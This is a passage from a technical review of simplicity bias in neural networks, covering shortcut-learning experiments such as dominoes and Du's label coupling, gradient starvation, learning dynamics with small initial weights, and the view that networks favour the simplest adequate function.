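A simple feature can also be unreliable because it is missing from some images. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) joined CIFAR-10 photographs to clothing images with the matching class number, and in their work with planted cues they varied the share of training images that carried the cue. The network has to use the photograph to classify an image without the cue. But following the cue whenever it is present does not increase the training loss, so a network could learn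 both features and still follow the cue whenever they conflict. Training discourages this only if the cue is wrong in some of the training images.

### When the digit only narrows the choice

*Neural Networks Are Implicit Decision Trees* (Du, 2023) uses a dataset in which the digit narrows down the label but never determines it, whereas in dominoes the digit alone is always or nearly always enough to predict the label. The label is the class of the photograph, which is automobile, cat, dog or truck. The digit one appears with automobiles and cats, and the digit two with dogs and trucks, so the digit rules out two of the four classes. Du calls this imbalanced label coupling. Du added the digit as a fourth channel beside the photograph's red, green and blue, instead of placing one image above the other.

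At test time, every digit appears with every kind of photograph. The confusion matrix, a table that counts how often a network gives each label to each kind of input, had a clear pattern. These were the usual predictions:

| Photograph | With the digit one | With the digit two |
|---|---|---|
| Automobile | Automobile | Truck |
| Truck | Automobile | Truck |
| Cat | Cat | Dog |
| Dog | Cat | Dog |

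The network classified 99.73% of the images containing the digit one as automobiles or cats, whatever the photograph showed. It usually gave whichever of those two labels was closer to the photograph, classifying 99.00% of the dogs as cats. Its overall accuracy was 49.24%, close to the 50% expected from this pattern, because half of the test images carry a digit that rules out the correct answer. It still distinguished vehicles from animals correctly in 96.83% of cases, compared with 98.30% for a network trained on photographs alone.

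The revised paper, *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, includes a control in which the digit gives the label and the photograph only narrows it. Automobiles appear with ones and twos, and cats with sevens and nines. The network went by the digit and was right 99.24% of the time. If networks always began with whichever half narrows the choice, this one would have labeled a one beside a cat as a seven or a nine. Du also built a three-level version, in which a white corner patch narrows the digit and the digit narrows the photograph. The network's errors followed that order. A fully connected network with ten hidden layers behaved similarly.

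Du concludes that networks consider features in order of complexity, as a decision tree does when it tests one feature and then another. The confusion matrix supports this description of the networks' answers, but it doesn't show that the computation happens in stages. Suppose the photograph of a dog gives 4 points to "dog", 3 to "cat", 1 to "truck" and 0 to "automobile", while the digit one gives 10 points each to "automobile" and "cat". A single addition then produces the same answer as the tree, because the totals are 13 for "cat", 10 for "automobile", 4 for "dog" and 1 for "truck".

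The experiment shows that a fairly deep preference for the digit can coexist with heavy use of the photograph. This adds to the 2020 result, in which the photograph had almost no effect. But the training data only required the network to separate automobiles from cats, and dogs from trucks. It never had to tell a cat from a dog without the digit, so when it labels a dog as a cat, it may only have recognised an animal. Du adds that such an extreme hierarchy may be hard to observe in practice, because the datasets were built to bring it out.

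### Digits on top of photographs

The digit can also be the more complex half. In another of Du's datasets, the digit determines the label, and a white corner patch appears in one place with ones and twos and in another with sevens and nines. When Du combined patches and digits freely, every prediction followed the patch. Du also inverted the colours of only the digits zero to four in the training set. The network then labelled every digit on a white background as a digit from zero to four, and every digit on a black background as one from five to nine. It labelled most fours on a black background as nines.

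*When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Hidayat, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Delft, places black silhouettes of handwritten digits on CIFAR-10 photographs. Each of the ten digits has its own set of *N* photographs, which no other digit shares, so a network can take a shortcut and classify the training images by recognising individual photographs. This requires remembering ten photographs when *N* = 1, which may be easier than learning the many shapes of handwritten digits, and 640 when *N* = 64.

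Hidayat tested the networks on the same photographs but gave each digit another digit's backgrounds. When each digit had few backgrounds, a small convolutional network followed the background almost every time. Its accuracy was 37.5% with four backgrounds per digit, 71.3% with eight, and above 91% with 32 or more. A network trained on the digits without backgrounds reached about 94%, so the silhouettes were readable. Two larger networks did worse with eight backgrounds, at 13.0% and 26.6%, although Hidayat excluded some runs that did not fit the data.

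This small study used one artificial dataset and trained with squared error instead of the usual cross-entropy, which did much worse with eight backgrounds. Still, the networks went from following the background to mostly ignoring it, even though it was fully reliable in training at every value of *N*. Full reliability is therefore not enough to produce extreme simplicity bias. The shortcut must also be easier to learn than the alternative, and that depends on details of the construction, such as how many pictures represent the shortcut.

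The table collects the results of plain training. "Conflict" means that the parts point to different labels.

| Dataset | Agreement in training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-part collages, Teney and colleagues | All parts always agree | One part informative, the others random | 99.7% for the digit, 50.0–51.2% for the others |
| Dominoes, Kirichenko and colleagues | 100% | Worst group, halves in conflict | 0% |
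| Dominoes, Kirichenko and colleagues | 99% or 95% | Worst group, and top half blacked out | Bottom half learned well |
| Digit with car or truck, Vasudeva and colleagues | 95% | Worst group | 0.81% with SGD, 14.17% with Adam |
| Ten-class dominoes, *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* | 100% | Random pairing | Mainly the digit |
| Imbalanced label coupling, Du | Each digit with two kinds of photograph | Every pairing | 49.24%; vehicle or animal right in 96.83% |
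| Digits on photographs, Hidayat | Each background with one digit | Backgrounds exchanged between digits | 37.5% with 4 backgrounds per digit, 71.3% with 8 |

### Tests of reliance that disagree

These experiments used different tests, and their scores are not directly comparable. Shuffling a block leaves some images in which the halves still agree by chance. With $K$ equally common classes,

$$A_{\text{shuffled}} = \frac{1}{K}\,A_{\text{agree}} + \left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)A_{\text{conflict}}$$

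where each $A$ is an accuracy. A network that follows the digit completely therefore scores 50% after shuffling in a two-class dataset and 10% in a ten-class one, but 0% on conflicting images in both. Scoring only the conflicts makes the reliance easier to see.

Swapping a block for one from a chosen wrong class gives no extra information when there are two classes, but with ten it lets an experimenter count how often the prediction moves to the new block's class. In Hidayat's test with eight backgrounds per digit, a single network was wrong 28.7% of the time and gave the background's label 26.9% of the time, so nearly all of its errors were the kind the shortcut would cause. A low count is weaker evidence, because a background can also disturb a prediction without moving it to the background's class.

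All of these tests can miss an influence that is too weak to change the predicted class. Lubana and colleagues call a network invariant to a change only if the change does not raise its loss. This standard is stricter because the loss depends on the size of the class scores as well as on which score is highest.

Replacing a block with a black, grey or averaged image removes its information without adding a contradiction, and can lead to the opposite conclusion from a test with contradictory blocks. Kirichenko and colleagues observed this with Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. They trained a network on images in which waterbirds always appeared on water and landbirds on land. Its accuracy on the worst group of a test set with mixed backgrounds was 38.4%, but rose to 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The first result suggests that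 the network depends heavily on the background, while the second suggests that it can recognise the birds well without it.

Both can be true of one network. Kirichenko and colleagues found that its logits were roughly the sum of a contribution from the bird and one from the background. Suppose a positive score means "waterbird", a waterbird contributes +2, and the background contributes +3 for water and −3 for land:

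| Background behind a waterbird | Total score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Water | +5 | Right |
| Plain grey (contributes 0) | +2 | Right |
| Land | −1 | Wrong |

The grey test measures whether the network can recognise the bird without a conflicting background, while the conflict test measures whether the bird outweighs a background that points to the wrong label. Some of the gap between the two results evidently arises because unfamiliar scenery makes the birds harder to recognise. A network trained only on birds against grey could not have learned any link between background and label, yet its accuracy also fell, from 95.5% on grey to 75.2% on the worst group with real backgrounds. The networks had also trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, before they saw Waterbirds, so much of their ability to recognise birds may have come from that earlier training.

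A blank block can also push the network towards one class. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that, in dominoes, a network may treat a black top half as a one, because a one has fewer white pixels than a zero. Suppose the black half contributes +3 towards "truck" and an automobile contributes −2. The total is +1, so the network classifies every automobile as a truck. Its accuracy on automobiles is then 0%, even though the photograph affects its score. This may partly explain why Vasudeva and colleagues' SGD networks scored only 1.66% on the worst group with the top half blacked out. When they retrained only the last layer of the same networks on data with balanced groups, accuracy on the worst group of ordinary test images rose to 71.04%, so the networks could extract much more from the photographs than the black-half score suggested.

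## The view that features learned first stop the learning of the rest

One explanation of simplicity bias is that, during training, the weights that detect a digit grow faster than those that would detect a car or a truck, leaving the slower weights too little error to learn from. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) contrasts such explanations, which use simplified models of how networks learn, with those based on which functions a network's design favours. The best support for explanations based on training comes from networks small enough to analyse by hand.

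### The first step on a linear and a slab coordinate

Shah and colleagues proved their theorem for examples that are lists of $d$ numbers. The first number is the label, +1 or −1. The second is a 3-slab, which is 0 for every negative example and +1 or −1 with equal probability for every positive one. Each of these two numbers alone determines the label. The other $d-2$ numbers are random noise.

The network has one hidden layer of $k$ units, and its score is

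$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{k} v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_{ij}\,x_i\Big)$$

ReLU is an activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A unit is active for an example if its inner sum is positive. Each output weight $v_j$ is set at random to $+1/\sqrt{k}$ or $-1/\sqrt{k}$. Training changes only the input weights $w_{ij}$, which start as small random numbers. The loss is the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-yf(x))$, which is zero when the score $f(x)$ has the right sign and a size of at least 1. Training takes a small number of large steps, each on a fresh batch of examples.

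Under these assumptions, for large $d$, the size of every unit's linear weight ends near $2/\sqrt{k}$. Its slab weight stays close to its initial value, at most on the order of $1/(\sqrt{dk}\,\log d)$. The network still classifies nearly all new examples correctly.

A single gradient step shows where the difference comes from. Take one unit with output weight $v$, and let $\eta$ be the step size. While every example still has some loss, a step changes the unit's weight on coordinate $i$ by

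$$\Delta w_i=\eta\,v\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,x_i\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{unit active}\}\,\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. For the linear coordinate, $y\,x_1$ is always 1, so the average is just the share of examples for which the unit is active. With small random weights that share is about 0.5.

For the slab coordinate, $y\,x_2$ is 0 for the negative examples, which make up half the data. It is +1 for one quarter and −1 for another. The average is therefore

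$$\tfrac14\big[\Pr(\text{active}\mid x_2=+1)-\Pr(\text{active}\mid x_2=-1)\big]$$

The two kinds of positive example push a unit's slab weight in opposite directions, and the pushes cancel unless the unit already responds more to one kind. At the start of training it responds almost equally to both, because noise dominates its input. With $d=100$, the 98 noise weights together are about ten times the size of a typical slab weight. A unit with a typical slab weight is therefore active for about 54% of the examples on one side of the slab and 46% on the other. The net push on the slab weight is a quarter of that difference, or 0.02, and the push on the linear weight is 25 times as strong.

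The linear weights also all move in a useful direction, because each push has the same sign as the unit's output weight. The direction of a slab push depends on the direction of the unit's random starting weight.

The gap widens after the first step. A unit with a positive output weight now has a linear weight much larger than its noise weights, so it is active for nearly every positive example, whatever the slab value. A unit with a negative output weight is active only for negative examples, where the slab coordinate is 0. If the linear weight is three times the combined size of the noise weights, the activation rates on the two sides of the slab are 99.90% and 99.81%. The slab push is about 0.0002, while the linear push is still 0.5. After $t$ steps, $yf(x)$ is about $t\eta/4$, so with a step size $\eta$ of 0.4, the loss reaches zero after about ten steps.

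The linear coordinate thus fits the data before the slab weight has grown. The slab weight stalls because the units no longer distinguish the two sides of the slab, not because the training signal runs out. The hinge loss has a constant slope wherever it is above zero, and the proof shows that every example keeps some loss until the last step, so each example gives as strong a training signal at the end as at the beginning. The loss reaches zero and ends all learning only after the slab weight has stalled.

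Shah and colleagues add that the result holds even when the gap between classes is much smaller on the linear coordinate than on the slab, and for very wide networks. The setting also favours the linear coordinate for reasons besides simplicity. The network has no constant terms, so a slab value of 0 adds nothing to the score, and the slab coordinate alone would give every negative example a score of exactly zero. The proof also covers only very large $d$. It requires $d\ge\exp\big((8c_n/\eta)^2\big)$, where $c_n$ is at least 14, so for a step size of 1, $d$ must have more than 5,000 digits. At practical sizes, the evidence comes from the experiments with 50 coordinates.

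### Growth in proportion to size

Only one layer learns in the theorem. When both layers learn, a feature's early advantage compounds, because its influence on the score is the product of an input weight and an output weight, and the gradient of each is proportional to the other. If the two weights are equal, their product is a square, so in a simple model of this case each effective weight is $u^2$.

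Suppose every example contains a strong feature of strength 1 and a weak feature of strength 0.5, and both always point to the correct label. Then $yf=u_1^2+0.5\,u_2^2$, and gradient descent with very small steps gives

$$\frac{du_i}{dt}=2\,s_i\,g(t)\,u_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the strength of the feature and $g(t)$ is the error signal, which is the same for both features and measures how strongly the loss still pushes the score upwards. Each $u_i$ grows in proportion to its current size, so the weak feature, which has half the strength, has a growth factor equal to the square root of the strong feature's.

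Suppose $u_1$ and $u_2$ both start at 0.01 and training stops when the strong feature's weight $u_1^2$ reaches 5. By then $u_1$ has grown from 0.01 to 2.236, a factor of 223.6. $u_2$ has grown by the square root of that factor, 14.95, to 0.1495, so the weak feature's weight $u_2^2$ is 0.0224. The strong feature's weight is 224 times as large as the weak feature's.

In a plain linear model, each weight grows at a rate proportional to its feature's strength, whatever the weight's current size. If both weights started at zero, they would reach 5 and 2.5, a ratio of 2. The weak feature would add 1.25 to the score, compared with 0.011 in the squared model.

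The disproportion depends on how small the weights are at the start:

| Starting value of both $u$ | Weak feature's weight when the strong one's is 5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.224 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 0.0224 | 224 |
| 0.001 | 0.00224 | 2,236 |

Longer training would not close the gap. With initialization at 0.01, the strong feature's weight would have to reach 250,000 before the weak feature's weight reached 5. With cross-entropy, the error signal has already fallen to 1/75 of its initial value by the time the strong feature's weight reaches 5.

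### Gradient starvation

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020) centres on the fall in the error signal as the network learns to classify an example correctly. Under cross-entropy, the signal from an example is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. In a two-class problem, that signal falls from 0.5 when the logits are equal to 0.00005 when the correct label's logit is 10 higher. The network learns every feature in the example from this same signal, so a feature that it learns quickly leaves less signal for learning the others.

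Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate this view with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every diagram. A network can reach zero training loss by learning either to play chess or to follow the arrows. Once it has learned to follow the arrows, it can't reduce the loss further by learning chess, even though the book contains the information needed to do so. They see the failure to learn chess as the problem, since learning to follow the arrows does no harm by itself.

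Their formal analysis uses an idealised, extremely wide network whose output is a linear function of its weights. In it, features are not things like digits and photographs. They are independent directions in the table that records how each example's score responds to each weight. Each direction $j$ has a strength $s_j$ and a response $z_j$, the extent to which the network uses it. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

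$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)}<0$$

where the star marks the end of training. In words, making one feature stronger leaves the trained network less responsive to the other. The loss includes weight decay, which gives training a definite end point.

Whether this happens depends on the coupling between features, meaning how they are spread over the examples. If each example contains only one feature, learning the strong feature does not change the errors on the other examples. But if an example contains mostly the weak feature and a little of the strong one, learning the strong feature reduces the error on that example too, which leaves less signal for learning the weak feature. Pezeshki and colleagues derive starvation for two features of unequal strength and small coupling, where their approximation is accurate.

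They stress the role of cross-entropy. With squared error, the same idealised network learns each direction independently and at its own rate, but with cross-entropy the directions interact because the signal depends non-linearly on the total score. A feature can also lose its signal under other losses. If the squared-weight model above trains with squared error and a target of 1, it ends with a strong weight of about 0.995 and a weak weight of about 0.01. The error is then exactly zero, so the weak weight stops growing. Hidayat's comparison of the two losses suggests that the choice of loss may still affect the size of the effect.

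*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* explains that networks in this idealised, infinitely wide limit can only combine features that were fixed when training began. The strengths $s_j$ therefore stay constant, so the analysis covers competition for the error signal but not the compounding growth of the weights.

Pezeshki and colleagues also trained an ordinary network with 500 hidden units on two crescent-shaped groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the groups were shifted slightly to open a gap of 0.1 between them, the network learned to use only the horizontal coordinate, which put the boundary very close to some of the points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

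This fits gradient starvation, because the horizontal coordinate could remove nearly all the loss only after the shift. It fits equally well with the rival view that a network settles on the simplest adequate function. The shift made a straight boundary adequate, so such a network would also have changed from a curve to a line.

Starvation can also be useful when new data have the same dominant features as the training data, because ignoring the weaker features may protect the network from overfitting. For cases where starvation does harm, Pezeshki and colleagues designed spectral decoupling, which penalises large logits.

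### Learning in stages

Small starting weights also explain why networks tend to learn features one after another. In the squared-weight model, if every $u$ is exactly zero, every gradient is zero too, although the loss is far from its minimum. Such a point is a saddle, where the loss is flat but decreases in some directions away from it. A network with tiny weights starts near this saddle and stays there for a while, until the weight of the fastest-growing feature is large enough to move the network away. Once the network has fitted that feature, it comes close to another saddle, where the weights of the remaining features are still almost zero. It stays near that saddle until the next feature's weight has grown.

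Suppose instead that each feature has its own target, so that squared error pushes $u_1^2$ towards 1 and $u_2^2$ towards 0.5, and that both weights start at 0.0001. The stronger feature's weight reaches half its target at time 2.3, and the weaker feature's weight reaches half its target at time 4.3. When the stronger weight is at 90% of its target, the weaker one is at about 6% of its own. With smaller starting weights, the loss would have two clearer drops with a plateau between them.

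Yedi Zhang, Andrew Saxe and Peter Latham make the broadest claim for this mechanism in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias across Neural Network Architectures*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) covers the escape from the initial saddle and a bias towards low-rank weight matrices, which act along only a few directions.

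Learning in stages explains the order in which a network learns features, but it does not by itself explain why a network would never learn one. In the example with separate targets, the network eventually learns the weaker feature because part of the error can be reduced only by learning it. Extreme simplicity bias therefore requires both learning in stages and the loss of signal that occurs when two features always agree.

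### How a wide network comes to use a few directions

Tsoy and Konstantinov, in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, follow a network in which both layers learn. They assume cross-entropy, very small starting weights, a slightly smoothed ReLU, and gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. At first every score is close to zero, so every example sends the same error signal of ½ and the hidden units do not affect one another. A unit's growth rate then depends only on the direction $\hat v$ of its input weights:

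$$G(\hat v)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tfrac12\,y_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat v\cdot x_i)$$

The size of $G$ measures how closely the unit's activity matches the labels. Some units turn towards the directions where $G$ is largest and grow exponentially at a rate equal to its size. The others grow so much more slowly that they hardly influence the decision boundary. The number of directions where $G$ is largest depends on the data, not the network's width, so a network with thousands of units behaves like one with only a few.

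In Shah and colleagues' data without the noise coordinates, a unit that responds to the linear coordinate is active for all the positive examples, which are half of the data, so this formula gives a $G$ of 1/4. A unit that responds to one side of the slab is active for a quarter of the data, so its $G$ is 1/8. The growth rates differ by a factor of two, as the strengths 1 and 0.5 did in the squared-weight model, so the two units' contributions separate disproportionately, as they did in that model.

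These results on early training hold for very general data. To study training that continues forever, Tsoy and Konstantinov needed a more specific case, an XOR pattern. The positive examples lie in clusters to the left and right of the centre and the negative ones lie above and below it, so no straight line separates the classes. The winning directions point at the four clusters, and the chance that $m$ random units reach all four is at least about $1-4(3/4)^m$, which is 98.7% for 20 units.

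As training goes on, the units in these four directions grow without limit, and all other units become negligible by comparison. Tsoy and Konstantinov write that the network "forgets all features except those learned at the beginning of training". The forgotten features include those present at random initialisation, which are responses that the untrained units give by chance and that might have been useful for another task. The forgetting is relative, because the new weights become vastly larger but the mechanism doesn't erase the old ones.

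The proof assumes that a network of four units, one for each cluster, ends with all four equal in size and still pointing at their clusters. Tsoy and Konstantinov did not prove this, but they tested it in simulations where the units' starting sizes differed by a factor of up to 1,000, and the sizes became almost equal. The XOR data contain no other feature that predicts the label, so the result shows that a network keeps only a few directions, but not that it would learn the simpler of two features when either is enough to predict the label.

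To test this on images, they trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on the ten-class version of the digit and photograph data, with its usual starting weights divided by 32. At intervals during training, they applied a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the network's internal activations to test what can be read from them. The probe classified the photograph in images whose halves had been paired at random. Its accuracy peaked at about 45%. With a light penalty on the probe's weights, accuracy fell by 8.13 percentage points between the 64th and the 256th pass through the training data. Without the penalty, accuracy did not fall, but the probe's weights grew to about 50 times the size of those in the penalized probe.

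That is consistent with relative forgetting, which predicts that information about the photograph is still present late in training, but on such a small scale that a probe needs huge weights to read it. Weight decay is another possible cause, because it shrinks any weight that the loss does not maintain. The image network was trained with weight decay, but the mathematical analysis does not include it.

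### The maximum-margin puzzle

A well-known theorem appears to contradict this view. When a linear classifier is trained by gradient descent on data that a straight boundary can separate, it converges to the boundary with the largest margin. In the cow-and-camel example, the boundary with the largest margin gave equal weight to greenness and outline. A classifier trained by gradient descent should therefore learn to use every predictive feature.

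However, even a linear classifier that uses every feature can rely very little on some of them. The two measurements in that example had the same scale. If greenness is instead ±1 and the outline signal is ±0.01, the largest-margin boundary gives greenness 100 times as much weight as the outline. Greenness then contributes 10,000 times as much to the score, so the classifier labels a cow on sand as a camel.

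A large margin can also favour memorisation. Suppose that each of 100 training photographs has an outline signal of ±0.1, which is always right, and a greenness signal of ±1, which points to the wrong animal in five of them. Each photograph also has a unique detail of size 1 that a linear classifier can use to memorise it. A classifier could use the outline alone, but it would take a weight of 10 to give every photograph a score of 1, and the margin would be only 0.1. The largest possible margin is about 0.25. If the classifier with that margin is scaled to give every training photograph a score of 1 in the correct direction, greenness contributes 0.74 and the outline 0.17 when the two agree. The classifier handles the five exceptions mainly through their unique details. A new photograph in which the two signals conflict has no memorised detail to correct the score, so the classifier follows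 greenness and gets it wrong.

For networks that are not linear, the theorem concerns a different kind of margin. Tsoy and Konstantinov define the normalised margin of a two-layer network as

$$\gamma(\theta)=\min_i\frac{y_i\,f(\theta,x_i)}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}$$

where $\theta$ is the list of all the weights. This compares the lowest score with the size of the weights needed to produce it. It does not measure how far an input would have to move to change the prediction. Pezeshki and colleagues make a similar point: a network can have the largest margin in its hidden space and a small one in the space of inputs.

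In the squared-weight model, $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is $u_1^2+u_2^2$. Raising the score by 1 adds 1 to $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ through the strong feature and 2 through the weak one, so the solution with the largest normalised margin gives the weak feature no weight. For the data with one linear and one slab coordinate, the solution with the largest normalised margin likewise ignores the slab, if both layers are trained and the noise coordinates are left out. One unit that uses the linear coordinate can raise the score of every positive example by $b^2$ while adding $2b^2$ to $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$. Doing so through the slab takes two units, one for each side, and adds $4b^2$. The boundary with the largest margin in input space does use the slab, but this increases the margin only from 1 to 1.12.

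The guarantee for two-layer networks is also weaker than the one for linear classifiers. According to the earlier results that Tsoy and Konstantinov use, a network that reaches a small loss approaches weights that satisfy the first-order conditions for the largest normalised margin. Weights can satisfy these conditions without having the largest possible margin. The network also approaches them slowly. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's four-unit simulation, the gradients decayed so quickly that they had to increase the step size exponentially to see the final stage, which ordinary training would not reach.

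This resolves the puzzle but weakens the claim that the course of training alone causes the bias. In these small models, the feature that grows fastest also needs the smallest weights. A preference for small weights at the end of training would select the same feature, however training had proceeded.

### Predictions that depend on the route

To separate the explanations, an experimenter has to change the path training takes while keeping the network design and the data fixed. If features learned first block the rest, a network that already uses the complex feature should keep using it, because that feature also fits the examples and leaves little training signal for learning the simple one. A sufficiently strong preference for the simplest adequate function would move the network back to the simple feature. When Shah and colleagues started training from weights that already used the slabs,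 the bias fell somewhat. The starting point therefore matters, but the effect was too small to settle the question.

If the growth of weights compounds, smaller starting weights should make the bias more extreme. Tsoy and Konstantinov repeated their image experiment with starting weights of the usual size. The probe lost 6.43 percentage points of accuracy late in training, with an uncertainty of 2.43, compared with 8.13 for the smaller weights. The difference is in the predicted direction but too small to distinguish from chance.

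Gradient starvation also implies that any errors left after the network learns the simple feature should help it learn the complex one. When Tsoy and Konstantinov mismatched the digit and the photograph in 5% of the training images, the late loss of accuracy disappeared, but the simplicity bias remained.

Gradient starvation has most trouble explaining Shah and colleagues' experiment with a noisy linear coordinate and weight decay strong enough to prevent memorisation. The network never learned the slabs even though one training example in twenty kept producing a strong error signal, so a lack of signal cannot be the reason. The cancellation that weakens a slab's first gradient might be, since it does not depend on how much loss remains. However, the theorem covers only a 3-slab beside a linear coordinate without noise, and this experiment used 7-slabs.

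## The view that networks choose the simplest adequate function

A rival explanation is that the bias toward simple functions exists before training, because most settings of a network's weights compute simple functions. When training finds a setting that fits the labels, that setting therefore nearly always computes a simple function. In MNIST-CIFAR, a rule based on the digit and a rule based on the photograph both fit every training label. On this view, the network uses the digit because the digit rule is simpler, and the order in which its weights grow matters little.

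### Counting the functions that random weights produce

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a network small enough for them to count its functions. It has seven inputs and one output, each 0 or 1, with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units between them. The inputs have 128 combinations, so a function is a list of 128 outputs, and there are $2^{128}$ possible functions, about $3.4\times10^{38}$. The researchers sampled as many as ten billion sets of random weights, without any training, and counted how often each function appeared.

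If every function were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. Instead, some functions came up again and again. Their frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, under which the function ranked $r$ has probability

$$P(r)=\frac{1}{r\,\ln 2^{128}}\approx\frac{1}{88.7\,r}$$

By this formula, the most common function appears in about 1.1% of draws, more than $10^{36}$ times as often as it would if all functions were equally likely.

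To find out whether the common functions were simple, Valle Pérez and colleagues needed a measure of complexity. The ideal one is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the list of answers, but no algorithm can compute it in general. They used Lempel-Ziv compression instead. This method reads the 128 answers in a fixed order and builds a dictionary of the patterns it meets. A function that always answers 0, or that copies its first input, needs a small dictionary, while a list made by tossing a coin needs a large one. All the common functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, in line with a bound of the form

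$$P(f)\le 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}$$

where $\tilde K(f)$ is the estimated complexity of function $f$, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. The bound comes from algorithmic information theory. It does not prove that networks have a bias, only that any bias must favour simple functions, so the evidence for the bias is the sampling itself.

The choice of complexity measure made little difference, as probability also fell when the shortest logical expression for the function grew longer. For a larger test, the researchers gave random weights to a four-layer convolutional network and used it to label 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They measured complexity as Arpit and colleagues had, by the share of images for which a small change flips the label. Again, the more probable labelings were simpler.

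### From random weights to trained networks

Suppose that training picks at random from all the weight settings that fit the training labels $S$. The probability of ending with a function $f$ that fits them is then

$$P(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

where $P(S)$ is the total probability of all the functions that fit. Any two of these functions keep the odds they had before training. If each extra bit of complexity halves a function's probability, a rule that is 30 bits simpler than another is about a billion times as likely. More data of the same kind does not change these odds, because both rules go on fitting. This would explain why networks ignore the photograph when the digit is always right.

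Training examples can rule out a simple rule that makes mistakes. A rule that is wrong on a share $\epsilon$ of inputs fits all $m$ random examples with probability $(1-\epsilon)^m$. With 64 examples, this probability is 0.1% for a rule with a 10% error rate and 53% for a rule with a 1% error rate.

A mild preference for simple functions would not be enough, because complex functions are much more numerous. The number of functions of complexity $K$ roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If the probability of each function halves with each extra bit, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. With a weaker bias, most random networks are complex.

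Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested this by changing the strength of the bias. They used ten-layer networks with the tanh activation function. When they drew the weights with a standard deviation of 1, all levels of complexity were about equally likely. With a standard deviation of 8, most of the functions were complex, although the simplest ones were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function.

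They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs, from 1,000 random starts, until the networks made no training errors. When the target function was simple, the networks with small starting weights did far better on the other 64 inputs. Their most common solution was usually simpler than the target, while the networks with large starting weights usually found something more complex. Both kinds did badly on very complex targets. Mingard and colleagues also predicted how complex the trained networks would be by multiplying the share of random networks at each level of complexity by $(1-\epsilon)^m$, using the most accurate functions at that level. The predictions closely matched the networks that SGD produced.

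Fully connected networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 also generalised worse with larger starting weights or more layers, but the researchers could not repeat the full prediction for networks this large. In the published version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), they write that the bias exactly offsets the growth in the number of functions.

### Which designs favour simple functions

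Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, argue that the bias comes from particular components and that neural networks as such do not have it. They gave random weights to networks with two inputs and evaluated each one on a grid of 64 by 64 points, which turns the function into a grey picture. They then split the picture into waves and took the average frequency, weighted by the strength of each wave:

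$$C(f)=\frac{\sum_k|\tilde f(k)|\,\lVert k\rVert}{\sum_k|\tilde f(k)|}$$

Here $\tilde f(k)$ is the strength of the wave with frequency $k$. A function that varies slowly has a low $C$. Two other measures, one based on polynomials and one on Lempel-Ziv compression, gave similar results.

Networks with ReLU units produced simple functions almost every time, regardless of depth or weight size. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activations, complexity rose steeply as depth or weight size increased. One reason is that doubling the weights and constants of a ReLU layer doubles its output, while doubling them in a tanh layer makes each unit switch more abruptly. The number of units per layer had no effect. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, lowered complexity, and multiplying activations by one another raised it. These components had similar effects in an untrained version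 of the language model GPT-2, and its random output was fairly repetitive by default.

The researchers also built a network with no preference among frequencies. With random weights, its functions looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it generalised so poorly that they call it practically useless. They also repeated an experiment by Chiang and colleagues, who drew random weights without gradient descent and kept the networks that fit the training data. Networks selected this way generalise well if they have an ordinary architecture, but not if they have the one with no frequency preference. These two results are the best evidence that the architecture can supply a simplicity bias by itself and that gradient descent does not always supply one.

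If so, changing the design should change which functions a trained network can learn. Teney and colleagues trained networks to add several whole numbers from 0 to 15 and report whether the remainder after division by $M$ was in the lower half of its range. A smaller $M$ makes the answer alternate more rapidly as the sum grows. ReLU networks solved the task for $M=10$. For $M=7$ and $M=4$, they could fit the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. Some networks with other activations solved all three versions once the researchers tuned a constant $\alpha$ that multiplies the input to every activation function. The best $\alpha$ was larger for the harder tasks.

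One test of shortcut learning used images of a handwritten digit beside a band of uniform colour. Each label was a number that rose with both the digit and the intensity of the colour, so a network could fit the labels either by recognising the digit or by using the simple linear relation between colour and label. At test time, the researchers randomised either the digit or the colour. Networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations learned the colour more easily when $\alpha$ was small. They were most accurate on the digit at an intermediate $\alpha$, which makes untrained networks moderately complex, and less accurate on it at larger values.

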